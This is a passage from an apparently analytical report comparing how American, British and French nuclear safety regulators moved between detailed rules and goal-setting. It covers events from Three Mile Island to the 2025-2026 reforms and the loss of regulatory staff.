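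The NRC took over the regulatory staff, the advisory committee and the rules. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, it did not have to promote the industry, and its commissioners made the final decisions on safety. The recruitment problem that had deterred Congress in 1957 was less severe by now, because two decades of licensing had trained specialists. These specialists had also begun to apply the new rule on emergency core cooling. In November 1974 the advisory committee finished reviewing the calculation models that vendors had submitted under that rule (*Report on Evaluation Models for Commission Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, 1974).

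The national laboratories went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, not the NRC. The NRC could pay them for safety research but did not run them, and few of its own staff had built or operated the reactors they were judging. It had inherited enough expertise to check a vendor's calculations and dispute the assumptions, but it still depended on the vendors for designs and on the utilities for information about what happened in their plants. Reports of malfunctions at several plants went unanalysed until March 1979, when a similar fault, a valve that stuck open, led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

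## American nuclear power since 1979: from detailed rules towards performance targets

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control room instruments did not clearly show the leak. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped.

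Walker and Wellock point out that the AEC and the NRC had assumed that cooling water was most likely to escape through a break in a large pipe. The AEC had written its detailed core cooling rule mainly for that accident, and regulators had given much less thought to a small leak that operators then made worse. A detailed rule protects best against the accidents its writers foresaw. The NRC first responded by trying to foresee more accidents and writing more rules.

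### More requirements and two inspectors at each plant

*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from the non-profit Energy Innovation Reform Project, says that the early Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tried to regulate "power plants not people". After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators. It required each company to plan for evacuating everyone within 10 miles of its plant. It also set up an office to analyse reports of malfunctions, so that a warning from one plant would reach the others.

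The AEC had already tried resident inspectors at two sites, because inspectors from its regional offices made only brief and infrequent visits. The NRC expanded the trial in 1977, and after Three Mile Island it decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant. By the early 1980s inspection hours had doubled and the number of inspection procedures had more than doubled, so residents struggled to finish on schedule.

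The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Utilities had already complained in a 1981 survey that the stream of new regulatory orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. No company had ordered a new reactor since 1978, so the NRC was shifting its attention from designs to about 100 working plants.

### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, so in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the navy's first nuclear submarine, and he and other navy veterans brought some of the government's experience of running reactors to the industry.

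INPO usually evaluates each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. It also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and circulates the lessons. It has no legal power to close a plant. It exerts influence through chief executives, who learn how their plants compare with others, and through the industry's mutual insurer, which considers the evaluations when it sets premiums.

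INPO gave the companies expertise in operating reactors, as distinct from the vendors' expertise in designing them. This operating expertise made it more reasonable for the NRC to let companies choose their own methods. But INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders find it hard to separate its effect on safety from the effect of the NRC's stricter oversight in the same years.

### Calculating the chance of an accident

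To relax its rules safely, the NRC needed a way to tell important requirements from trivial ones. Its traditional method, called defence in depth, was to imagine "credible" accidents and require several layers of protection against each. This worked well at Three Mile Island, where the containment held, but the NRC could not use it to tell whether adding another expensive layer would make a plant noticeably safer.

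In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a severe reactor accident. Too few such accidents had happened to calculate the chance from past cases, so Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment. They divided each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimated how often each failure occurred and combined the results.

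To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Either of two emergency pumps can then keep the core from melting, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But suppose a fire or some other single cause also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts. The core then melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years, so an analyst who overlooked the shared cause would underestimate the frequency of meltdowns by a factor of 11.

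In March 1975, a technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

Rasmussen's final report appeared that October and concluded that nuclear power posed a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics replied that the team had missed many routes to an accident and that the data did not support the executive summary. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. But Longstreth and colleagues write that later analysis found the report had correctly identified the type of risk behind that accident. The method was more useful for finding weak points than for reassuring the public with a single number.

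Estimates of accident risk were still imprecise in the 1980s. An NRC review found that the true chance of a core melting could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate. For 100 reactors, an estimate of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years means one a century, but with an error of that size the true rate could be anywhere from one a decade to one a millennium. That range is too wide for deciding which rules to relax. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supported the NRC's decision to use risk assessment only as a supplement to its other methods.

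Better data and further research, much of it prompted by Three Mile Island, gradually improved the estimates. In 1988 the NRC asked all operators to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, which they did largely through risk assessments. In 1991 the NRC completed a study of the risk of severe accidents at five plants, which it called a "significant turning point". In a 1995 policy statement, the commissioners unanimously encouraged the use of risk assessment throughout regulation, partly to remove unnecessary burdens on companies.

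Even then, the commissioners put defence in depth ahead of risk assessment. In 1997 they required a new Westinghouse design to include a system for spraying water inside the containment, although the plant's risk assessment indicated that it was safe enough without one.

### The maintenance rule

The NRC had meanwhile begun to write rules that focused on results. It estimated in 1985 that poor maintenance had directly caused more than 35 percent of the abnormal events it had reported to Congress over the previous ten years. That year the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all the water feeding its steam generators, partly because nobody had tested or maintained the backup pumps. The industry said it was already improving and a maintenance rule was unnecessary, but the commissioners adopted one in June 1991.

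Under the maintenance rule, a company sets performance goals for equipment that matters to safety, monitors the equipment against them and takes corrective action when it falls short. It can skip the goals for equipment if it can show that its preventive maintenance already keeps that equipment reliable. The company decides how to maintain the equipment, including how often to change the oil in a generator. It might decide that an emergency diesel generator should fail no more than once in 50 starts. If the generator failed three times in 50 starts, the company would have to find out why and fix the problem, but could choose how.

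Regulators usually call this maintenance rule performance-based, and it does judge maintenance by measurable results. But the company chooses the target, so the rule is also partly management-based. To judge whether a target of one failure in 50 is demanding or lax, an inspector needs risk assessments and failure records from many plants, which an inspector working from a checklist would not need.

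### The Towers Perrin report

The NRC found it harder to change how inspectors worked than to change a rule. In 1987 it told them to spend more time watching what happened in the plant and less time reviewing documents. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that NRC policies and practices were a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". The report was the industry's case against its regulator. Walker and Wellock say the firm prepared it for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, while Longstreth and colleagues say several utilities commissioned it.

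Towers Perrin largely accepted the official rules, which it thought kept plants safe, but objected that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Forty-one percent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing an NRC request. It wanted the NRC to supervise inspectors more closely, concentrate on the most important hazards and give companies more freedom to choose their methods.

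The NRC accepted some of this. Ivan Selin, its chairman at the time, said the agency might be imposing more costs "than justified by health and safety". In 1995 the NRC's inspector general found that resident inspectors did not clearly understand performance-based inspection, and the agency revised the inspectors' guidelines and training. The NRC also gave companies more ways to complain.

Other critics thought the NRC was too lenient. For years, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut had moved the whole reactor core into a storage pool during refuelling, although the rules allowed only a third. The NRC knew, but acted only after employees complained. An internal review found that the practice posed little danger, but the case embarrassed the agency, and it began to enforce minor rules more strictly. In 1997 GAO criticised the NRC for tolerating declining safety at some plants.

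### The Reactor Oversight Process

In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted an approach based on risk and performance. In response, the NRC suspended its existing system for rating plants, consulted the industry and tried out a replacement at eight reactors. The replacement, called the Reactor Oversight Process, took effect across the country in 2000.

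Each company reports a set of performance indicators, such as how often its reactor shuts down unexpectedly. NRC inspectors look for problems that the indicators would miss. If a problem affects the chance of core damage, the NRC estimates how much the problem has raised that chance and gives the problem a colour based on the estimate.

| Colour | Increase in the chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
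| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A plant with only green results gets the standard inspection programme. Plants with worse results get more targeted and in-depth inspections, according to GAO. Companies can still dispute a finding, but they have to argue about probabilities instead of an inspector's general impression of the plant. The industry liked the new system, and so did a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that had led the attack on the AEC in the 1970s.

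The move towards performance-based regulation mainly changed how the NRC decided which violations deserved attention. The agency kept its resident inspectors and most of its detailed rules, including the limits on core cooling.

The order of events counts against a simple link between expertise and detailed rules. The NRC relaxed its oversight as it learned more, and only after it had decades of operating data and a measure of risk that the companies also accepted. The Reactor Oversight Process came twenty-five years after Rasmussen's report. Domenici's threat explains the timing of the change better than risk assessment does, but without risk assessment the NRC would have had little to replace its inspectors' ratings with.

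Better-run plants also made the change easier. In the 1980s American reactors ran just over 60 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in France and 74 percent in Germany. By 2000 the American figure was above 90 percent. Most of that improvement came before the new system and so cannot have resulted from it.

### New reactors and the rewriting of the rules

The next round of reform concerned reactors that had not yet been built. The NRC had written many of its rules for water-cooled reactors, but companies now wanted to cool reactors with gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told senators in 2016 that applying the existing rules to these designs was like using specifications for catalytic converters to assess electric cars. A 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. The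 resulting rule, Part 53, became final on 30 March 2026, and companies can use it instead of the two older licensing routes.

Detailed approval of an untried design can cause trouble. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to receive a single licence covering both construction and operation, based on a design approved in advance. The builders then found they needed 180 changes, most of them small, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

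But new designs such as commercial molten-salt reactors lack the decades of failure records that made looser oversight possible for the old ones, so the large uncertainties of the 1980s are likely to return. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 partly addresses this problem. As Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports, companies may now support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy Department or the Department of War (formerly Defense). They must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. As in the 1960s, the government is helping to produce the basic evidence through a programme that the regulator does not run.

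Congress and the president have also pressed the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it new powers to hire and pay staff and required it to revise its mission to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". He set deadlines for licensing decisions and gave the agency 18 months for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

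That period ended in late November 2026 with much of the work still in progress. The largest proposal appeared in July and runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). On 11 September the agency proposed overhauling its licensing and oversight rules, which Newsroom America says would cut outdated requirements and add flexibility based on risk. The October rule on test data was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. In November the agency announced a rule to limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

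Some of the proposals would replace principles with numbers. Companies must currently keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. The NRC wants to replace this general principle with a graded system based on fixed thresholds, so that companies would know when they had done enough. A more detailed rule can therefore lighten the burden on companies. The NRC expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, though Longstreth and colleagues consider this very small for the industry's size.

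In a letter to the NRC's chairman, two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, count 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They support efficient regulation based on risk, but doubt that the agency has studied the combined effect of so many changes. They also ask what evidence of declining safety would lead the NRC to restore a requirement.

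### Can the NRC do this with fewer experts?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its rules while losing many of the people who know how to apply them. It had 2,885 employees on 19 January 2025, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*, down from more than 4,000 in 2010. The NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) reports that 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined between the start of 2025 and 19 April 2026. The net loss of 451 is about 16 percent of the January 2025 workforce. In September 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Power* put the net loss at about 500 over the two years to June 2026.

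The executive order called for job cuts outside reactor licensing. The NRC told the Senate in 2025 that it planned no compulsory cuts, but 112 employees accepted the government's offer to resign after a period of paid leave. They included eight resident inspectors and two senior reliability and risk analysts. Most of the 510 employees who left had retired. The NRC's head of personnel, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that the departure of so many senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum".

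Supporters of the reforms argue that the NRC can concentrate its remaining experts on the greatest risks. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the advisory committee's narrower role on these grounds. The agency finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11 percent under budget. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that another official credits AI with shortening reviews. Managers expect departures to slow to the usual rate of about 7 percent a year, and the NRC has resumed outside hiring.

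Commissioner Matthew Marzano called the decline in staff "untenable" if the NRC is to license reactors on time and oversee them effectively. His colleague Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost many subject experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Longstreth and colleagues, who favour faster licensing, think a wave of new applications calls for more experts. They warn that pressing staff to approve designs without a full review could increase risk and damage public confidence.

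Most of this argument is about workload, but the critics have the stronger case on performance-based rules. Ranking hazards by risk saves inspection time only if somebody can check the ranking. In the example of the two pumps, a company that overlooked the fire would submit a calculation that looked sound but gave an answer 11 times too low, and only an experienced analyst would be likely to notice. Fast reviews don't prove the critics wrong, because the NRC could work quickly and still miss errors. The TerraPower review also began in 2024, before most of the departures.

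The NRC has been slow to use the staffing powers Congress gave it to replace these people. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used only one of the three powers in the ADVANCE Act, to pay bonuses totalling $335,000 to 18 employees. NRC officials said they first needed to work out which skills the agency lacked. They intended to use a planning tool for this, but had delayed it several times and now expected to finish it by the end of December 2026.

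## British nuclear power: government origins without detailed rules

The British state built the country's first reactors, owned its first nuclear power stations and employed most of the people who understood them. According to the hypothesis, detailed rules should have followed. Instead, the regulator attaches the same 36 general conditions to every site licence, requires the operating company to argue in writing that the site is safe, and decides whether to accept the argument.

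Calder Hall in north-west England, the first full-scale civil nuclear power station, opened in October 1956. By 1965, Britain had more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025).

### Windscale and the first licences

In 1954 Parliament put nuclear research and production under a new state body, the Atomic Energy Authority. At Windscale, next to Calder Hall, the Authority ran two air-cooled reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Energy gradually built up in their graphite cores as neutrons struck them, and the operators released it from time to time by heating the graphite. In October 1957 this procedure went wrong, and fuel in one reactor caught fire. It burned until staff flooded the core with water. Radioactive iodine escaped, and officials stopped the sale of milk from about 200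 square miles of farmland.

William Penney, who ran the Authority's own weapons laboratory, led the inquiry. He found that the reactor's instruments were inadequate and that its operators had no proper manual for the heating procedure. The fire strengthened the case for having somebody outside the operating organisation check its judgement more than it strengthened the case for detailed operating rules.

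The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 made it illegal to run a reactor without a licence and let the responsible minister attach safety conditions. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began work the following year inside the Ministry of Power. The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the organisation that had caused the fire, and the Authority's remaining sites stayed outside the licensing system until 1990. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated the law and is still the basis of licensing.

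The inspectorate moved to the new Health and Safety Executive in 1975. It became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011 and an independent public corporation in 2014.

### Where the expertise lay

The Authority had the contributory expertise, because its engineers had designed and run the gas-cooled reactors that the first power stations were based on. Groups of private companies built those stations, mainly for the Central Electricity Generating Board, a state-owned body that supplied England and Wales and had its own nuclear laboratory at Berkeley in Gloucestershire. The inspectorate was small compared with these organisations.

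As in America, the government's expertise lay mostly outside the regulator. But Britain's generating board could analyse a reactor itself and defend the analysis, whereas American licence applicants were often utilities that had bought a finished design from a vendor. British inspectors could therefore expect a competent argument when they asked for one.

The inspectorate relied on licence conditions and judgement when it had the least experience, and continued to do so as it learned more. ONR now employs more than 600 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to review the system, reported that ONR's inspectors were widely regarded as experts. Britain counts against the second half of the hypothesis in particular, because its regulator acquired expertise and still did not write detailed rules.

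### What a licence requires

Most of the 36 conditions require the company to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety. Condition 28, for example, covers the inspection, testing and maintenance of equipment that could affect safety, but does not specify how often to test a pump. The company proposes the interval and must then keep to its own arrangements.

Condition 23 requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must identify the limits for running the plant safely, such as a maximum temperature, and these become operating rules the company must obey. The company must revise the safety case whenever it makes a significant change to the plant. A British nuclear plant therefore has plenty of detailed rules, but this is management-based regulation because the company writes them.

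ONR's inspectors judge safety cases using the Safety Assessment Principles and a large set of more technical guides. Both are guidance for inspectors and do not legally bind companies.

The legal test comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The courts developed this test in cases about ordinary workplaces, most famously a 1949 case about a coal mine.

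Suppose a new valve would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million over the life of a plant (the figures are invented). An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. ONR's guidance suggests that costs might have to exceed benefits by a factor of 2 where the risk to the public is low and by a factor of 10 where it is high. On those factors, the company could refuse the valve if the risk were low, because the cost is three times the benefit, but would have to fit it if the risk were high.

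Inspectors and companies hardly ever do this calculation. *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a study by the consultancy NERA, found only one cost-benefit analysis in a nuclear safety case despite repeated enquiries. Inspectors usually start from "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods for controlling a similar hazard. A company that follows good practice has normally met the legal test; otherwise, it has to show that its alternative is good enough.

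ONR also has nine sets of numerical targets, each with a level that a new plant should at least meet and a much lower one at which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Two of the upper levels are legal limits on radiation dose.

| Person | Legal limit (millisieverts a year) | Level at which inspectors stop pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Employee working with radiation | 20 | 1 |
| Member of the public | 1 | 0.02 |

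For comparison, the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical treatment. Even when the company meets the lower level, the law requires it to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

### A dispute over a fuel pool

Hitachi-GE, a Japanese-American reactor vendor, applied for a Generic Design Assessment of its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. In this voluntary process, the regulators examine a design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The vendor writes the safety case because there is no licensee yet.

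The design placed the pool for used fuel on the reactor building's operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. A crane would therefore have to lift heavy loads of fuel well above the ground, where a drop could be serious. Hitachi-GE claimed that its arrangement already reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and cited international operating experience as evidence.

Some ONR inspectors disagreed. They treated the 30-centimetre limit on lifting height at Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor, as relevant good practice. The vendor then had to show either that it could meet the limit or that the limit was not relevant to a reactor with such a different layout.

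An inspector proposed alternatives, including a second lifting system, a ramp and major changes to the building. One version of the ramp needed a 230-metre structure and would have meant redesigning most of the site. Fingleton considers the costs of these alternatives grossly disproportionate and writes that some would have increased the overall risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken a great deal of time and money.

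The system worked as intended in this decision, because the company could depart from an existing practice by giving reasons. Under a detailed rule with a 30-centimetre limit, it would have needed a formal exemption. But until the decision, the inspectors had treated a feature of one plant much like a rule. Fingleton gives the industry's version of events and does not publish the underlying evidence, so it is hard to judge how reasonable the inspectors' original concern was.

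### Why Britain did not follow America

In the 1950s, Britain and the United States both regulated nuclear power by applying a general principle to one reactor at a time. The question is why the United States moved to detailed rules by 1973 and Britain did not.

Britain did without detailed rules partly because its nuclear sites varied so much. The early power stations differed from one another, and the country's 36 nuclear sites now include fuel factories, submarine bases, research facilities and old plants being dismantled. Fingleton thinks goal-setting suits dismantling especially well, because the hazards change as the work proceeds. Britain also had fewer cases to decide, building 21 reactors in just under a decade, about as many as American utilities ordered in 1966 alone. Kaplow's argument that rules are worth writing when the same question keeps coming up therefore applied less strongly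 to Britain.

Having a few expert, state-owned operators also helped. Inspectors dealt with the same engineers for years and could settle what "adequate" meant through discussion. But this cannot fully explain why the system lasted, because goal-setting survived after the government sold most of its working nuclear power stations in 1996 and the French company EDF bought them in 2009. These relationships better explain when the system runs into trouble. Radov and colleagues heard the strongest complaints from vendors new to Britain, which had no established relationship with the inspectors. An experienced licensee told them that goal-setting could be better than detailed rules if the two sides had a good dialogue, but that firm rules might be better otherwise.

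Legal tradition probably matters more. In 1972 a committee led by Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, concluded that Britain had too many detailed safety laws. The 1974 Act replaced this approach with general duties for nearly every industry. Britain's offshore oil industry, which private companies developed, later had to produce safety cases too. If industries with different origins end up with similar rules in the same country, the country's law is a better explanation than the industries' origins. But the Robens report cannot explain why nuclear licensing began, because licensing started 13 years earlier. Fingleton's only explanation for national differences is a brief reference to history and legal systems, without evidence for either.

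Detailed rules may also come from conflict with outsiders. American opponents could question the regulator's experts at hearings and challenge its decisions in court, and one such dispute produced the core cooling limits. British opponents had fewer opportunities. They did get a long public inquiry into Sizewell B, and its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. The Executive did so the following year, and ONR's numerical targets derive from that document.

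British environmental regulation fits the same pattern. Fingleton describes it as more prescriptive than nuclear safety regulation, and notes that third parties can challenge the Environment Agency's decisions much more easily than ONR's. A regulator that must defend its decisions in court may prefer rules it can cite, or detailed rules may give opponents more grounds to sue.

### Who does the analysis

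Radov and colleagues report that the NRC appears to charge companies for eight times as many full-time inspectors per reactor as ONR does. EDF's British subsidiary did not dispute this and attributed it to the difference between detailed rules and goals. A regulator that writes detailed technical requirements has to do much of the analysis behind them, whereas under goal-setting the company does more of the analysis and the regulator reviews it.

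The figure came from ONR, which also commissioned the study, and Radov and colleagues warn that a reliable comparison would require many refinements. It also covers only what companies pay the regulator. If a British company spends more on its own engineers and consultants, some or all of the saving disappears. EDF, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station in Somerset, described about 300 meetings a year with ONR on the project, typically with ten people at each.

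The American checklist system needed relatively few offshore inspectors, but this comparison also suggests that detailed rules don't always save staff. They do if an inspector only has to check for a valve or a certificate, but they can require more staff than a safety case if the regulator also has to work out the correct technical answer for each plant.

### How goals turn into rules

The prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist who had run Britain's competition regulator, to lead the taskforce. In its final report in November 2025, the taskforce praised the safety record of British nuclear power but called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build it. One of its main complaints was that a system based on goals had become prescriptive in practice.

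According to Fingleton, companies treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements because following it seems easier than defending an alternative. When one company adopts an improvement, inspectors may regard it as good practice for the next, so standards rise even if the risk has not changed. In 2006, for example, the regulator lowered some of its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

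The public dose target shows how reasonable steps can lead to this. The Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of fatal cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionately less. A one-in-a-million risk therefore corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight. The target was meant to mark the point where inspectors stop pressing for lower doses, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators treat it as something to achieve.

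Hitachi-GE also added expensive air filters to its design, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Another company decided against modular construction, which could have saved a lot of time and money. This was partly because it thought the regulator would object, although the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked.

Grant (2025), in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, acknowledged on ONR's behalf that companies rarely challenge it. An independent review of ONR's culture had praised its technical expertise but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building, the challenge saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme.

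Fingleton's explanation involves a lack of expertise on both sides. Companies without enough experienced staff rely too heavily on the guidance, and inexperienced people tend to make overly cautious decisions. Contrary to the hypothesis, a shortage of expertise in Britain seems to make a general principle work more like a detailed rule, because following a written standard takes less skill than arguing about risk.

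Vendors had made much the same complaint to Radov and colleagues a decade earlier, saying that the design assessment had become prescriptive, with requirements that depended on the individual inspector. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, ONR wanted the company planning Hinkley Point C to show that it did not need a filtered vent, which lets gas out of the containment while trapping most of the radioactivity. The question took three years to resolve. The company had to analyse sequences of events with a probability of one in a billion or one in ten billion a year, and thought this excessive.

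A goal-setting system can therefore become as burdensome as a detailed one. In one respect it is worse, because a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable has no fixed end at which a company knows it has finished, as it does when it meets a numerical rule. In both systems, much of the burden comes from inspectors' informal expectations, which American utilities complained about in 1994.

It is far less clear how much money this wastes. The taskforce's interim report said that some countries build nuclear plants for about half the British cost, but it said only that regulation "may" explain a substantial part of the gap. Engineering skills and supply chains also differ, and Britain has not completed a reactor since 1995. The taskforce's examples come largely from people with an interest in cheaper approval. Extra scrutiny also has benefits. Radov and colleagues learned that ONR had found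 design problems that other countries' regulators had missed.

### Reform since 2025

The UK government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle. In March, it promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to carry them out by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. Some of its plans are milder than what Fingleton proposed.

| Fingleton's recommendation | Government's plan |
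|---|---|
| Ministers define tolerable risk, and risks below a set level normally count as low enough | An expert panel defines the terms, and regulators apply its advice "as appropriate" |
| Replace the "grossly disproportionate" test with a test of what is proportionate | Define "grossly disproportionate" in law |
| A commission takes the final decision on major nuclear questions | A commission settles disputes that regulators cannot resolve themselves |
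| Revise ONR's guidance so that nobody can mistake it for a set of requirements | Regulators publish revised guidance in December 2026 |

The first recommendation would add something close to a rule to a system built on principles, much as the NRC's proposed dose thresholds would. The NRC is also adopting a more goal-based approach for advanced reactors, so the two systems are becoming more alike.

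The government also plans to give ONR a legal objective to further the government's aims on economic growth, climate and national security. Fingleton insists that ONR's safety decisions must remain free from outside intervention. But the new objective would recreate some of the tension that troubled the American Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote the industry it regulated.

ONR has supported the reforms. Since March 2026 it has acted as lead regulator on projects involving several agencies. In a September letter to the Chancellor, it listed a more flexible way of assessing designs and new guidance on writing shorter, clearer safety cases (World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026)). It also issued a policy stating that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Over the summer ONR consulted on a new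 version of its Safety Assessment Principles, which it expected to publish in December (nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026)). In November ONR and the heads of nuclear companies sent the Chancellor a joint reply about changing the industry's culture (Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026)).

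The government has been slower. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late. The new commission should be fully working in summer 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

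Britain's experience with nuclear security suggests that moving from detailed rules to principles takes more than new guidance. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require each site to have an approved plan against theft and sabotage. For years the regulator specified in detail what these plans should contain. It issued more flexible model standards in 2012, and in 2017 ONR replaced them with principles that set outcomes and let companies choose their methods. The change took 14 years, even though the 2003 regulations remained in force throughout. Nuclear safety regulation drifted the other way, from goals towards detailed expectations, also without much change in the underlying law. In both cases the guidance and the habits of the people using it mattered more than the wording of the law.

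Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex dispute that the safety system needs loosening. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reforms rest on assumptions instead of evidence and play down safety risks. They suspect that the government is partly trying to sustain the industrial base for its nuclear submarines. ONR found in its latest annual report that the industry was operating safely but that its performance varied, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). ONR kept EDF's Hartlepool power station under "significantly enhanced" attention.

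The reforms will also need more skilled people. When a company departs from the guidance, it has to write a better argument, which an inspector then has to judge without relying on a standard. The government has promised to improve pay for specialist regulators, whose salaries have not kept pace with the skills required. The Environment Agency said in a letter to the Chancellor that finding enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms while continuing its existing work would be "critical".

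## French nuclear power: experts in a separate public institute

From the 1970s until 2025, France kept most of its nuclear safety experts in a different public body from the officials who made the decisions. Under the final arrangement, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) analysed the evidence and the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) decided. Neither belonged to EDF, the state utility that runs all the country's power reactors. As in Britain, the state developed nuclear technology, and for decades France also had few binding detailed rules.

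### From one organisation to three

In 1945 General de Gaulle founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) to develop civil and military uses of atomic energy. *Les conséquences d'une éventuelle réorganisation de l'ASN et de l'IRSN* (Fugit and Piednoir, 2023), a report for the French parliament's technology assessment office (OPECST), recounts that the engineers who designed the CEA's first installations also looked after their safety, without any formal procedure. In 1960 the CEA set up a safety commission to authorise installations, with four expert subcommittees to advise it. This separated expertise from decisions for the first time, but both remained inside the organisation that ran the reactors.

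EDF began building its first reactor in 1957 and took its plans to the CEA's commission, because nobody else in France could analyse them. EDF's representatives attended the meetings but left the room while the commission deliberated. In the late 1960s, after disputes between the CEA and EDF, ministers replaced the commission with an expert group that also included EDF and the Ministry of Industry.

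EDF then chose Westinghouse's water-cooled reactors over the CEA's gas-cooled design, and France built 58 of the Westinghouse type, mostly between 1971 and 1986. In 1973 the government created a regulator inside the Ministry of Industry, which started with three engineers and relied on the CEA for analysis. The government considered making the CEA's safety experts fully independent, but trade unions feared that this would begin the break-up of the CEA. As a compromise, the experts got their own institute within the CEA in 1976. The institute left the CEA in 2002 and became IRSN, and in 2006 the regulator left the ministries and became ASN.

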